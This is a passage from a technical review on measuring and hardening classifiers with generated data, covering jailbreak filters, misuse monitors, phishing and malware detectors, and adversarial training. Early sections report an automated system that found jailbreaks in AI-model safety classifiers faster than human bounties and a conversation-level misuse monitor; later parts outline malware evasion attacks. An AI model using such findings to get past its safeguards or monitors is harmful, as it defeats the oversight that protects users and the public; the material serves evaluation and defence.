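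Cunningham and colleagues also used the human attacks as test data. They assembled about 7,000 exchanges from participants whose attacks had never been used in training, much as a tester would use a held-out generator. Only about 1.4% of these attacks succeeded against the best probe. The set allowed quick comparison of many designs, but none of its attackers had been trying to beat a probe. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human testing in addition to the benchmarks.

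### Automated attackers

More recent results complicate that advice. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September.

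Anthropic's Anvil system was compared with the best human bounty submissions on eight challenges, each against three generations of classifier. It did better in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over seven weeks and found a severe failure on only one of eight questions and weaker failures on three more, according to a Chinese report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In a separate cybersecurity test, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

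The 24 biological comparisons aren't independent, since an attack on one generation of classifier may well work on the next, but 23 wins and a tie are still hard to explain by luck. The contrast with 2025 probably comes as much from the kind of test as from better models, because Anvil searches for errors while the 5,681 attempts were a fixed set. A search like this doesn't measure the share of attacks that the filter blocks, so its successes can't be compared with the 95%.

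An automated attacker could have caught the 128-token error only if developers had run it against the complete service rather than the classifier alone.

Live use provides another check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after it has answered. Since June 2026 the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. On Claude Fable 5 it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the final filter refused, which would be high for a system that blocks answers but may be acceptable for one that helps people decide what to review. Because the stronger classifier supplied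 the labels, the 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

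## Can generated data show how often a classifier fails?

If a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 generated inputs wrong, its error rate on that generator's output is about 6%. Its error rate on real inputs may be quite different. Let p(x) be the share of real inputs that are x, and g(x) the share of generated ones. Let e(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The gap between the two error rates is

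$$\sum_x g(x)\,e(x) - \sum_x p(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x \big[g(x) - p(x)\big]\,e(x)$$

Only inputs that the classifier gets wrong add to its failure rate. The generator therefore doesn't need to match reality everywhere, but it has to produce those inputs as often as they really occur. Otherwise, the failure rate on generated data matches the real one only if the generator's mistakes happen to cancel out. Testers can rarely check this, because they would need to know how often the classifier fails in live use, which is what they wanted to measure.

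Suppose 90% of live phishing emails lead to fake login pages, 9% contain fake invoices and 1% are replies inserted into a real conversation. A filter that misses 1% of the first kind, 5% of the second and 60% of the third has an overall miss rate of 1.95%. If a generator writes login emails in place of the inserted replies, the measured miss rate is 1.36%, about 30% lower, although only 1% of the emails differ in kind. If the generator writes equal numbers of each kind, the measured miss rate is 22%.

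If a share d of a generator's output doesn't match the real distribution, the measured error rate can be off by up to d. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time, but it could make a 1% miss rate look like 2% or zero. A generator must therefore be much more accurate to give a useful error rate for a good security filter than for a poor one.

### What a search's success rate measures

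A search that continues until it finds an error, like the one by Song and colleagues, can succeed for every seed whether the classifier makes mistakes often or rarely.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share r of a generator's output, and a search makes k independent attempts for each seed. The chance that it finds at least one error is

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

The latent search by Maryam and colleagues generates at most 6,250 images per seed. With k at that maximum, the search succeeds for 99.8% of seeds against a classifier with r at 0.1%, and for practically all seeds against one with r at 1%. The success rates are nearly the same, although the second classifier makes ten times as many errors. If the tester stops after 100 attempts, the first classifier's figure falls to 9.5%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Real searches use the classifier's scores as a guide, so they usually need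 fewer attempts than this.

To estimate r itself, the tester has to draw inputs at random and count all of them, including those that the classifier gets right.

### No failures in n tests

Random testing may find no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after 3,000 tests without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.6/n.

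Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a filter, the equivalent question is whether the test would have detected a failure. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but then n is the size of the subgroup. If the 3,000 tests cover ten kinds of attack equally, the bound for each kind is 1%.

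The tests also have to be independent. A tester who has a language model rewrite 500 emails six times each gets 3,000 tests, but Toth and colleagues found that versions of the same email often fail together. In the worst case, six rewrites of an email give no more information than one, so the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%.

Above all, the bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If the generator never writes inserted replies, a filter that catches every login and invoice email but misses 60% of inserted replies would pass a million tests without an error, giving a bound of 0.0003%. If inserted replies make up 1% of live attacks, the filter's live miss rate would be 0.6%, or 2,000 times the bound.

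### Small groups

Generated data may still help when a tester has some real examples but too few for a precise estimate. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues tested this on medical and financial records in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023). Their method, 3S Testing, trains a generator on the real test set, generates many records from one small group, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them.

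A generator trained only on the test set adds no new observations, but it can learn from the whole set how the features relate to one another and apply that to a group with few records. For example, if income depends on education in much the same way for everyone, the large groups provide information about the small one. But if the small group is different, the generator may apply a pattern that doesn't hold there.

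Van Breugel and colleagues compared the estimates with the classifier's accuracy on a much larger set of real records. Across five datasets, 3S's estimates for small groups were generally closer than the ordinary test set's. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, 3S's average error was 11.9 percentage points, against 20.3 for the test set. Something other than small samples probably contributed to the test set's error, because the study excluded groups with fewer than 100 records, and with 100 records chance alone should produce an average error of at most about 4 points.

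The choice of generator greatly affected the results. The next table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for five racial groups in a set of census records. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the generated data is from real data, and is 0 when their distributions are identical.

| Generator | Divergence | Group with 86% of records | 9% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
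| CTGAN (a GAN for tables) | 0.03 | 0.3 | 17.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.09 | 16.3 | 26.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 26.0 |
| TVAE (a VAE for tables) | 0.505 | 25.9 | 35.4 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |

The normalizing flow's divergence was only 0.06 higher than CTGAN's, but its estimates were useless. Even CTGAN's estimate was off by 17.6 points for the second-largest group. That group had roughly 190 of the test set's 2,100 or so records, and counting the classifier's mistakes on them would typically have given an estimate off by about 2 points (if its true accuracy was around 85%). For the smallest groups, with about 21 records each, counting would have been off by about 6 points, and CTGAN's estimates were much closer. Without the larger set of real records, a tester couldn't have known which groups to trust CTGAN on.

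Disagreement between generators can partly show when an estimate is unreliable. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators from different random starting points and use the average estimate plus or minus two standard deviations as an interval. With five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than intervals from resampling the test set and contained the true value more often. They found intervals 10 to 20 points wide for groups with fewer than ten real records, and treat that width as a sign to collect more data. But all the generators learn from the same records. If a kind of attack is missing from those records, the generators will probably all omit it and give similar estimates, so the interval will be narrow even though the estimates don't account for that attack.

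### Populations that have shifted

3S can also estimate how a classifier would do on a different population. The tester specifies new proportions for some features, x_c, and the generator fills in the rest:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x_c)\; p_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_c)$$

The method assumes that the other features still depend on x_c as they did before. Van Breugel and colleagues tried it with prostate cancer records. They trained seven classifiers and a generator on American patients, then estimated the classifiers' accuracy on British patients from a few features of the British population. The estimates were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the American test set was off by 25.8 points, and resampling that set to match the British features still left an error of 18.0. Three specialised methods were off by 20 to 25 points, even though they used British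 records that were complete except for the outcomes.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption, however. The estimate was poor when van Breugel and colleagues used only one feature from the British data, and it improved as they added more. In a similar test on Covid-19 patients from two regions of Brazil, 3S was off by 4.5 points on average but by 17.8 for one classifier, a neural network.

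A bank could use this method to test how its fraud classifier would cope if its customers were younger. The method is less suited to attackers who change their methods, because that also changes how the features relate to each other. For example, an email from a known supplier may have been a good sign until criminals started taking over suppliers' accounts. Van Breugel and colleagues exclude this kind of change, known as concept drift, from their work.

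### Training and testing on one generator's output

The classifiers in the 3S experiments were trained on real data. Testing is much less reliable when the classifier was trained on data from the same generator that supplies the test. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) trained a neural network on one part of a dataset they had generated and tested it on the rest. Averaged over five datasets, the network scored 0.841 on the generated test data but only 0.738 on real data.

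A generator makes mistakes, such as linking two features that have no real connection. A classifier trained on the generated data learns the false link, which raises its test score because the generated test data contains the same link. On one artificial dataset, the network scored 0.819 on generated data and 0.508 on real data, where guessing would give about 0.5. The bias varies too much between datasets to subtract. The generated test overestimated the network's score on three of the datasets, was almost exactly right on one and underestimated it on another.

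The generated test also ranked classifiers in the wrong order. For cancer records, logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) did best on real data but came fourth of seven on the generated test. The generated test favoured XGBoost, a more complex method that came fourth on real data.

When van Breugel and colleagues instead tested each classifier on the output of other generators, trained separately on the same real data, the classifiers ranked in the correct order. With 20 generators, the average score was 0.724, slightly below the 0.738 measured on real data. Using held-out generators therefore removes much of the bias, at least on these datasets, but it can't remove mistakes that all the generators share.

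### A lower bound on the real error rate

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, tried to get a guarantee from generated data. Their tester has a few hundred labelled real examples and a generator that can make any number more. The method divides the space of inputs into regions, each centred on one real example. In words, their result is that the real error rate is at least the error rate on generated data, minus the average difference between generated and real examples in the same region, minus an allowance for chance. In symbols,

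$$F(P_0,h) \;\ge\; \left(\sqrt{F(G,h) - \epsilon_h(G,S) - B + D} - \sqrt{D}\right)^2$$

Here F(P₀, h) is the real error rate of the classifier h, F(G, h) is its error rate on the generated set G, and S is the real sample. If g_i of the g generated examples fall in region i, the other terms are

$$\epsilon_h(G,S) = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{g}\,\epsilon(G_i,S_i), \qquad B = C\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta_2}\sum_i \left(\tfrac{g_i}{g}\right)^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\hat a}{g}\ln\frac{1}{\delta_1}$$

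The term ε(G_i, S_i) is the average absolute difference in loss between the generated and real examples in region i. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this is the share of pairs of generated and real examples in which the classifier is right on one and wrong on the other. C is the largest possible loss (1 in this case), and â is the highest true error rate in any region. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. When the generated set is large, D is close to zero, so the right-hand side is roughly F(G, h) − ε_h − B.

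The proof assumes that the real examples are a random sample of live inputs and that F(G, h) is at least ε_h + B. It also assumes that the generator produces inputs in each region as often as they occur in live use. This assumption is the hardest to satisfy because it is a coarser version of the condition that the generator match reality where the classifier errs. Hoang Thanh and colleagues don't know the live proportions either, so their method estimates them from the generator.

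The formula also limits what generated data can contribute. If the classifier gets the real example in a region right, every generated error in that region adds the same amount to F(G, h) and to ε_h, so it cancels out. Only regions around real errors can raise the bound, and the generated data in effect determines how much weight each real error gets. A new attack that resembles a real example the classifier gets right therefore has no effect on the result, however often the classifier misses it.

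The experiments used tables of bank and census records. These are some of the error rates, with bounds at a confidence of at least 80%:

| Records and classifier | Real error rate | Lower bound | Error rate on generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, random forest | 11.7% | 11.5% | 21.4% |
| Bank marketing, neural network | 10.5% | 7.8% | 18.5% |
| Credit cards, random forest | 20.3% | 19.6% | 24.0% |
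| Credit cards, gradient boosting | 17.4% | 13.0% | 20.9% |
| Census, logistic regression | 21.0% | 19.2% | 21.0% |

The plain error rate on generated data sometimes matched the real one and was sometimes nearly double it, while the bound stayed below the real rate in every row. But the generator was trained on the same large real dataset used for the "real error rate" column, and a tester with that much labelled data wouldn't need a generator.

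In a more realistic trial on the bank marketing records, Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained generators on only the 500 examples in the small test set. The error rate on generated data rose to 35–48%, while the real rate was about 10%. Part of the reason may be that the rarer class made up 40% of the small set but only 12% of all the records, and the generators would have copied the small set's mix. The bounds were much closer to the real rate, at 7–9%.

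The method's settings need careful choice, because some of them put the supposed lower bound above the real error rate. Hoang Thanh and colleagues could tell which settings were good because they knew the real rate. They recommend ranges that worked on their data, but they haven't tested the method on text or images. Since they have no matching upper bound, the method could at best show that a filter misses more than its developer says, not that the filter is good enough to use.

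### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Another approach keeps real inputs and generates only the labels. In *prediction-powered inference*, a machine labels a large number of real inputs, people label a few, and the tester uses the human labels to correct the machine's average mistake. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply this to measuring how well models perform. For an error rate, the estimate is

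$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat e_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e_i - \hat e_i\big)$$

The first sum covers the N inputs with only machine labels, and ê is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the machine's label. The second covers the n inputs that people have also labelled, and e is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the human label.

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 emails, and a filter disagrees with its labels on 6% of them. Analysts and the model then both label another 400. On those 400, the filter's error rate is 5% by the model's labels and 8% by the analysts' labels. The model's figure is 3 points too low, so adding 3 points to the original 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9%. This is higher than the analysts' 8% because the error rate by the model's labels was lower on the 400 emails than on the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 were slightly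 easier than average.

The precision depends on how often the machine and the analysts disagree about whether the filter was wrong. Suppose this happens on 20 of the 400 emails, or 5%. The machine overlooks 16 real errors and reports 4 false ones, which gives the difference of 12 emails, or 3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance, which in this notation is

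$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - (\theta-p)^2}{n}$$

where p is the machine-labelled error rate, θ the true one and d the rate of disagreement. With p at 6%, θ at 9% and d at 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 8% with a standard error of about 1.4 points. To match the corrected estimate without the machine, the analysts would have to label about 570 emails.

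That gain is close to what Boyeau and colleagues found in practice. They estimated the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers from a small number of labelled photographs, and used each classifier's confidence in its own answers in place of machine labels. The estimates were about as precise as they would have been with 50% more human labels. When GPT-4o mini judged which of two chatbot answers was better, the gain was 20–25%.

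A poor judge can make the estimate worse. In the email example, the correction stops helping once the disagreement passes about 7%, and at 10% the standard error is 1.6 points. Boyeau and colleagues therefore multiply the machine's labels by a weight λ between 0 and 1 in both sums, and choose the λ that gives the lowest variance. If the machine's labels are worthless, λ falls to 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

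Judge models have biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found some even in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the least affected of the older models compared. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that an unbalanced set of examples in a judge's prompt could raise the accuracy the judge reported but not lower it. Prediction-powered inference can correct for such a bias on average, provided the judge works the same way on the labelled and unlabelled inputs. If the tester changes the judge's prompt after labelling the 400 emails, the 3-point correction may no longer fit the other 10,000.

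The method corrects labels but doesn't make inputs more realistic. Boyeau and colleagues call their data "synthetic", but the photographs in their ImageNet test are real and only the labels come from a machine. Both sets of inputs must represent live use. If all the emails in the example came from a generator, the 9% would be a sound estimate of the filter's error rate on that generator's emails. If only the 10,000 came from a generator and the 400 were real, the formula would still give 9%, but the one-point difference from the analysts' 8% might only mean that generated emails are harder to classify than real ones.

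Testing on real emails brings back the problem that attacks are rare. If one email in 5,000 is phishing, a random sample of 400 will probably contain none, so almost all the errors in the estimate will be false alarms. To estimate the miss rate, the tester needs a random sample of real attacks, including some that the filter let through and nobody reported.

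## Does training on generated data make a classifier more robust?

Developers add generated inputs to a classifier's training data for three reasons, and each requires a different test. If they have too few real examples of an attack, they can test the classifier on real examples held back from training. If they want the classifier to keep up as attacks change, they have to test it on real attacks that appeared later. If they want it to resist people who try to evade it, they have to attack the retrained classifier again.

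### Filling gaps in scarce data

Kanchi and colleagues tried to fill gaps in the training data for seven security tasks, using six existing generators and one of their own, called Nimai. For each task, they generated examples of the rarer classes until all classes were the same size, then retrained the classifier on the real and generated rows. For the task of detecting networks that hijack internet routes, they added 146 generated hijackers to the 17 real ones, to match the 163 harmless networks. All the test data was real, so the classifiers couldn't score well just by learning a generator's quirks.

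Nimai is a VAE whose latent space consists of discrete codes from a learned list. It encodes a real row as a series of codes, blanks some of them out, and has a small language model fill in the blanks from the remaining codes and the row's class. The decoder then turns the result into a new row. The new row stays close to the original when few codes are blanked out, but can come from anywhere in the class when all of them are.

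The table shows relative changes in the F-measure, so the 32.6% gain for route hijackers is a rise from 60.5 to about 80. "Unclear" means the result varied too much over ten runs to count, and "failed" means the generator produced no usable data. Cryptojacking is secretly using someone else's device to mine cryptocurrency, and Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom.

| Method | Cryptojacking | Route hijackers | Malware families | Malware using Tor |
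|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimai, close to a real row | +17.4% | +32.6% | +6.9% | −3.2% |
| Nimai, anywhere in the class | +3.9% | +27.7% | +11.7% | −3.9% |
| CTAB-GAN+ (GAN) | +5.8% | +14.8% | +13.5% | unclear |
| TVAE (VAE) | +2.0% | −20.8% | +11.5% | −16.0% |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | failed | unclear | +14.3% | −21.8% |
| TabSyn (VAE and diffusion) | unclear | unclear | failed | −19.5% |
| REaLTabFormer (language model) | failed | −15.4% | failed | +16.4% |
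| GReaT (language model) | failed | −71.7% | failed | failed |
| SMOTE (no generative model) | +14.2% | +12.6% | unclear | unclear |

SMOTE, a much older method, creates a new row by picking a random point on the straight line between a real row and one of its neighbours. On cryptojacking it achieved most of Nimai's gain, so it is probably worth trying before training a generator. It helped much less with detecting route hijackers, where Nimai's advantage is large.

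The data shortage in the malware-family task is artificial, because Kanchi and colleagues trained on only 434 of the 10,868 available files. The classifier's macro F1 was 84% with those files and reaches 98% with all of them, so collecting more real data, where possible, is a good alternative to using generated data.

To find out why the generated rows helped, the researchers examined 50 test cases per task that the classifier got wrong before the rows were added but correct afterwards. The features that mattered most in those cases had become more varied and more evenly spread in the training data. This fits the idea that the generated rows filled gaps, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the researchers looked only at cases that had improved.

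### Where generated data failed

Of the six existing generators, only CTAB-GAN+ ran on all seven tasks. GReaT, which writes each row out as text, failed on six. One pass through the cryptojacking data would have taken it about 5,714 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In the malware-family task, each row came to about 17,000 tokens, but its language model accepted at most 1,024. TabDDPM produced only harmless samples for the cryptojacking task, and a classifier trained on them labelled everything harmless. TVAE ran for 100 hours on one task without generating any usable rows.

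Generated data mostly failed to improve classifiers on three tasks, even when the generators ran. Only REaLTabFormer reliably helped detect malware that uses Tor, a task in which harmless and malicious traffic overlap heavily. SMOTE improved the sorting of website cookies into four privacy categories by 2.2%, but no generative model reliably helped with that task. No method reliably helped identify a computer's operating system from its traffic.

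Adding generated rows may not help when the training rows contradict each other, as they do in the cookie data. There, 3,707 training rows, about 18% of the total, have the same features as a row with a different label. A generator that learns from these rows will produce more contradictory rows. Kanchi and colleagues tested this on the route-hijacker data by giving 20% of one class the other class's label. The generators that had raised the F-measure on the original labels then lowered it by up to 37%.

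Rows of mostly zeros may be another obstacle. Zeros make up 99% of the values in the cookie data and 79% in the operating-system data. When Kanchi and colleagues reduced the 13 operating systems to five that are easier to tell apart, SMOTE still gave no improvement, which suggests the zeros are the problem. But they report this check only for SMOTE, so it isn't clear that a generative model would have failed too.

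### Keeping up with changing malware

For the second aim, Kanchi and colleagues trained a classifier on one month of Windows malware and tested it on the next twelve. The classifier sorts malware into families and is never given harmless programs, so its errors are malware put in the wrong family, not malware mistaken for harmless programs. They studied the five of 40 families on which it got clearly worse. The decline was steepest in months 5 and 6.

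Their recovery method selects files from a later month that the classifier is unsure about. Analysts label between 9 and 64 of them, and Nimai generates about five variants of each. It fills up the rest of the training set with new rows based on the original month. The table gives the macro F1 for the two worst months:

| Training data added | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 33.6 |
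| The newly labelled files only | 34.4 | 33.4 |
| Rows generated from the original month | 58.0 | 43.1 |
| New files, their variants and rows from the original month | 59.8 | 53.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a 60.4% improvement with as few as 64 new labels, is the relative gain in month 6, from a score of 33.6 to 53.9. Nearly half of that gain came without new labels, because rows generated from old malware had already raised the score to 43.1. In month 5, the new labels made no statistically significant difference.

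Adding the labelled files alone had no effect, which suggests that the variants made the difference. However, a few dozen files carry little weight in a training set of hundreds, and adding five variants of each gives them more. Kanchi and colleagues didn't compare the variants with five exact copies of each file, so the benefit may come partly from the extra weight.

The reported scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Kanchi and colleagues tried new files from every earlier month for each test month and reported the best result. A defender wouldn't know in advance which earlier month would work best. A macro F1 of 54 is still poor, and the recovery method gave no improvement in the other ten months, when the classifier had declined less.

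Kanchi and colleagues left the third aim, resistance to deliberate evasion, for future work. A classifier that recognises more ordinary malware may be just as easy to fool on purpose.

### Attack, label and retrain

The usual defence against evasion is *adversarial training*, which repeats three steps:

1. Attack the current classifier. Starting from each training example, search for a change that makes the classifier's error as large as possible.
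2. Label the result. Developers reuse the old label for small changes to an image, but a rewritten email or program needs a check.
3. Retrain on the results and go back to step 1, because the retrained classifier has different weaknesses.

Anthropic's filters for AI models got worse when researchers trained them on generated attacks without such a check.

For images, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the procedure as

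$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

Here S(x_i) contains every image within the allowed distance of training image x_i, L is the loss, and θ stands for the classifier's weights. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the retraining. In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so a common approximation takes ten steps along the gradient. Each step changes every pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, and any pixel whose total change exceeds 8 levels is reset to that limit.

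If developers generate attacks and retrain the classifier only once, it learns to resist an attack on its previous version. That protection can disappear as soon as the attacker retrains the generative model, as happened in Hu and Tan's malware experiment.

### Generated images in adversarial training

Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. With too little, a classifier's accuracy under attack starts to fall on test images while still rising on training images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues tried to supply the extra data with generators trained only on the original training set. The generators produce ordinary images, which developers attack during training just as they attack real photographs.

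RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It tests each classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that may change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and lowers a score if someone finds a better attack. The first four classifiers in this table have nearly the same design, and the last is larger:

| Year | Extra training images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
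|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | Real photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

By 2021, generated images were about as useful as extra real ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used half as many images from a newer diffusion model and gained more than four points. So the quality of the images matters as well as their number.

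Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the 2024 record and estimated how far this approach can go. They trained classifiers of many sizes on generated sets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted the loss to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of weights in the classifier and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E′ is the loss that remains however large they get. B′ and E′ depend on image quality, measured by FID. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

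In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some attacked images that had fooled their best classifier. They estimate that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label, so human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Changing each pixel by 8 levels can evidently make a small, blurry picture of a horse look like something else. When an image no longer fits its label, adversarial training that reuses the label teaches the classifier a wrong answer, and the leaderboard counts some right answers as errors.

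The record has hardly changed since. The 2024 classifier was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Wang and colleagues still led RobustBench in April with about 42.7%. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), all 98 robust classifiers on the main CIFAR-10 list date from 2018 to 2024, so the list may also have stalled because few people submit to it.

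Huang and colleagues added a loss term that trains the classifier to represent an attacked image much as a diffusion model represents the original. This improved accuracy with and without attacks, on top of the gain from training on generated images.

Developers could also train on generated images that are misleading from the start. Beerens and colleagues propose this use for their deceptive digits, but they did not retrain a classifier on them, so the benefit is unknown. Because the digits mostly cause the same mistakes as one pixel-based attack, training directly on images from that attack might work as well. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) reports a test of a related method, which steers a diffusion model towards images that a classifier gets wrong. Adversarial training with these images made classifiers more robust.

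### Generating representations instead of programs

Attacking malware detectors in a training loop is slower because every altered program should still work. Rullo (2026) argues in *Phantomware* that defenders with only a few samples of a new malware family shouldn't generate evasive programs. The search for such programs needs a well-trained detector to test them against, and it may find few or none, or find ones that are too alike.

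Phantomware instead generates the numbers that a detector computes from a program. Rullo used MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes and reduces them to 128 numbers before its last layer decides whether the file is malicious. The method has four steps:

1. Select 1,000 harmless files whose numbers are closest to those of the new family, and 1,000 at the outer edges of the harmless files.
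2. Subtract the average of these harmless files from the average of the malware. Give more weight to the numbers that separate the two groups cleanly. The result is a direction Δ from harmless towards malicious.
3. Take a selected harmless file's numbers g and move them part of the way:

$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha\Delta, \qquad \alpha \text{ random between } 0.1 \text{ and } 1$$

4. Label the results as malware and retrain only the detector's last layer on 50 of them, along with about 2,000 real files.

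To simulate a new campaign, Rullo trained MalConv on only five files from one family, plus about 44,500 malware files from other families, and tested it on the family's ten most recent files. Across 57 families, MalConv missed 60 of 570 files, all of them in 23 families. After retraining with Phantomware for those 23 families, MalConv missed 12 files.

The false-alarm rate rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. The increase is unsurprising, since a vector with α at 0.1 differs only slightly from a harmless file but still gets the label "malware".

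Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more malware, and Rullo doesn't compare the two versions of MalConv at the same false-alarm rate. Some of the gain may therefore come from the detector simply raising alarms more readily. Another of Rullo's experiments also suggests this. When the direction Δ came from a randomly chosen other family, detection was lower for 14 of the 23 families but no lower for the other nine.

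### Are evasive programs too few and too similar?

Rullo's formal argument is correct but limited. It shows that no attack can guarantee an evasive variant of every malware file, because some files may have none. But if no working variant of a file gets past the detector, the detector doesn't need hardening against variants of that file. The proof also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the search for a variant fails in practice.

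Rullo also measured how many evasive programs attacks produce, by running 11 attacks on the five files from each of the 57 families. Individual attacks were unreliable, and one produced only seven evasive programs. The published counts for all 11 attacks add up to 4,336 evasive programs from 285 files, or about 15 per file, and every family yielded at least some. The paper reports 1.383 per file as the average for all the attacks combined, but that is the average per attack. A shortage of evasive programs is therefore a problem for a defender who uses one attack, but much less so for one who uses all 11.

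The complaint about similarity has better support. More than half of the 4,336 programs came from a single attack, which shifts a program's sections and inserts new content. The original MalConv caught one of the ten test files from a family called Vflooder. After retraining on 49 programs from the section-shifting attack, it caught four. When it was retrained instead on five programs from an attack that extends the file header, it caught all ten. But the header attack is also a search for evasion, so this supports using several attacks and checking the results rather than abandoning evasive programs.

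When Rullo retrained MalConv on evasive programs from all 11 attacks, it did about as well as it did with Phantomware on 18 of the 23 families and worse on the other five. It also raised more false alarms on average, with a rate above 10% for three families. Phantomware's clearest advantage is speed. It took about six minutes per family, while all 11 attacks together took roughly 11 hours, even though Rullo didn't check whether the altered programs still worked.

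Two of the claimed advantages are weaker than they look. Phantomware always produces output because adding two lists of numbers always gives a third, but that third list may not correspond to any real program. Phantomware also needs a well-trained detector, just as the attacks do, because without one the 128 numbers would carry little information about malware.

### Training and testing on the same attack

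A classifier trained on generated attacks can learn to recognise the tool that made them. If every evasive program in the training data ends with the same kind of padding, the retrained classifier may learn to flag the padding. It will then catch nearly everything else the tool produces, but it will still miss malware hidden in other ways, and it will flag harmless programs with similar padding. A tester can check for this by applying the tool to harmless programs and counting how many the classifier flags.

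A score against one attack is also only an upper limit. If a classifier's accuracy is A_k against attack k, an attacker who can choose among several attacks for each input faces an accuracy of

$$A_{\text{all}} \le \min_k A_k$$

For example, if a detector catches 96% of the files altered by one tool and 60% of those altered by another, an attacker who tries both tools on every file fails on at most 60% of them. If the tools never succeed on the same file, the attacker fails on 56%.

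In one example from RobustBench, adding MeanSparse to the 2024 record holder appeared to raise the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the original 73.71%. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused attacks made against the classifier it was built on.

The leaderboard's scores also apply only to small pixel changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leaderboard's classifiers using three ways of measuring the size of a change and found failures that don't show up with a single measure. The generated images in *AdvDiffuser* fooled what were then the leaderboard's most robust classifiers nearly 100% of the time.

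Malware studies have often trained and tested classifiers on the same attacks. Rullo names several, including a study of EXE-scanner, an extra detector trained only on evasive programs. Adding it raised detection from 91% to over 97% on test programs made with the same attacks as the training programs. Rullo also cites a study of different attacks, models and datasets by Zainab and colleagues, in which adversarial training helped in some cases but didn't consistently protect against other attacks.

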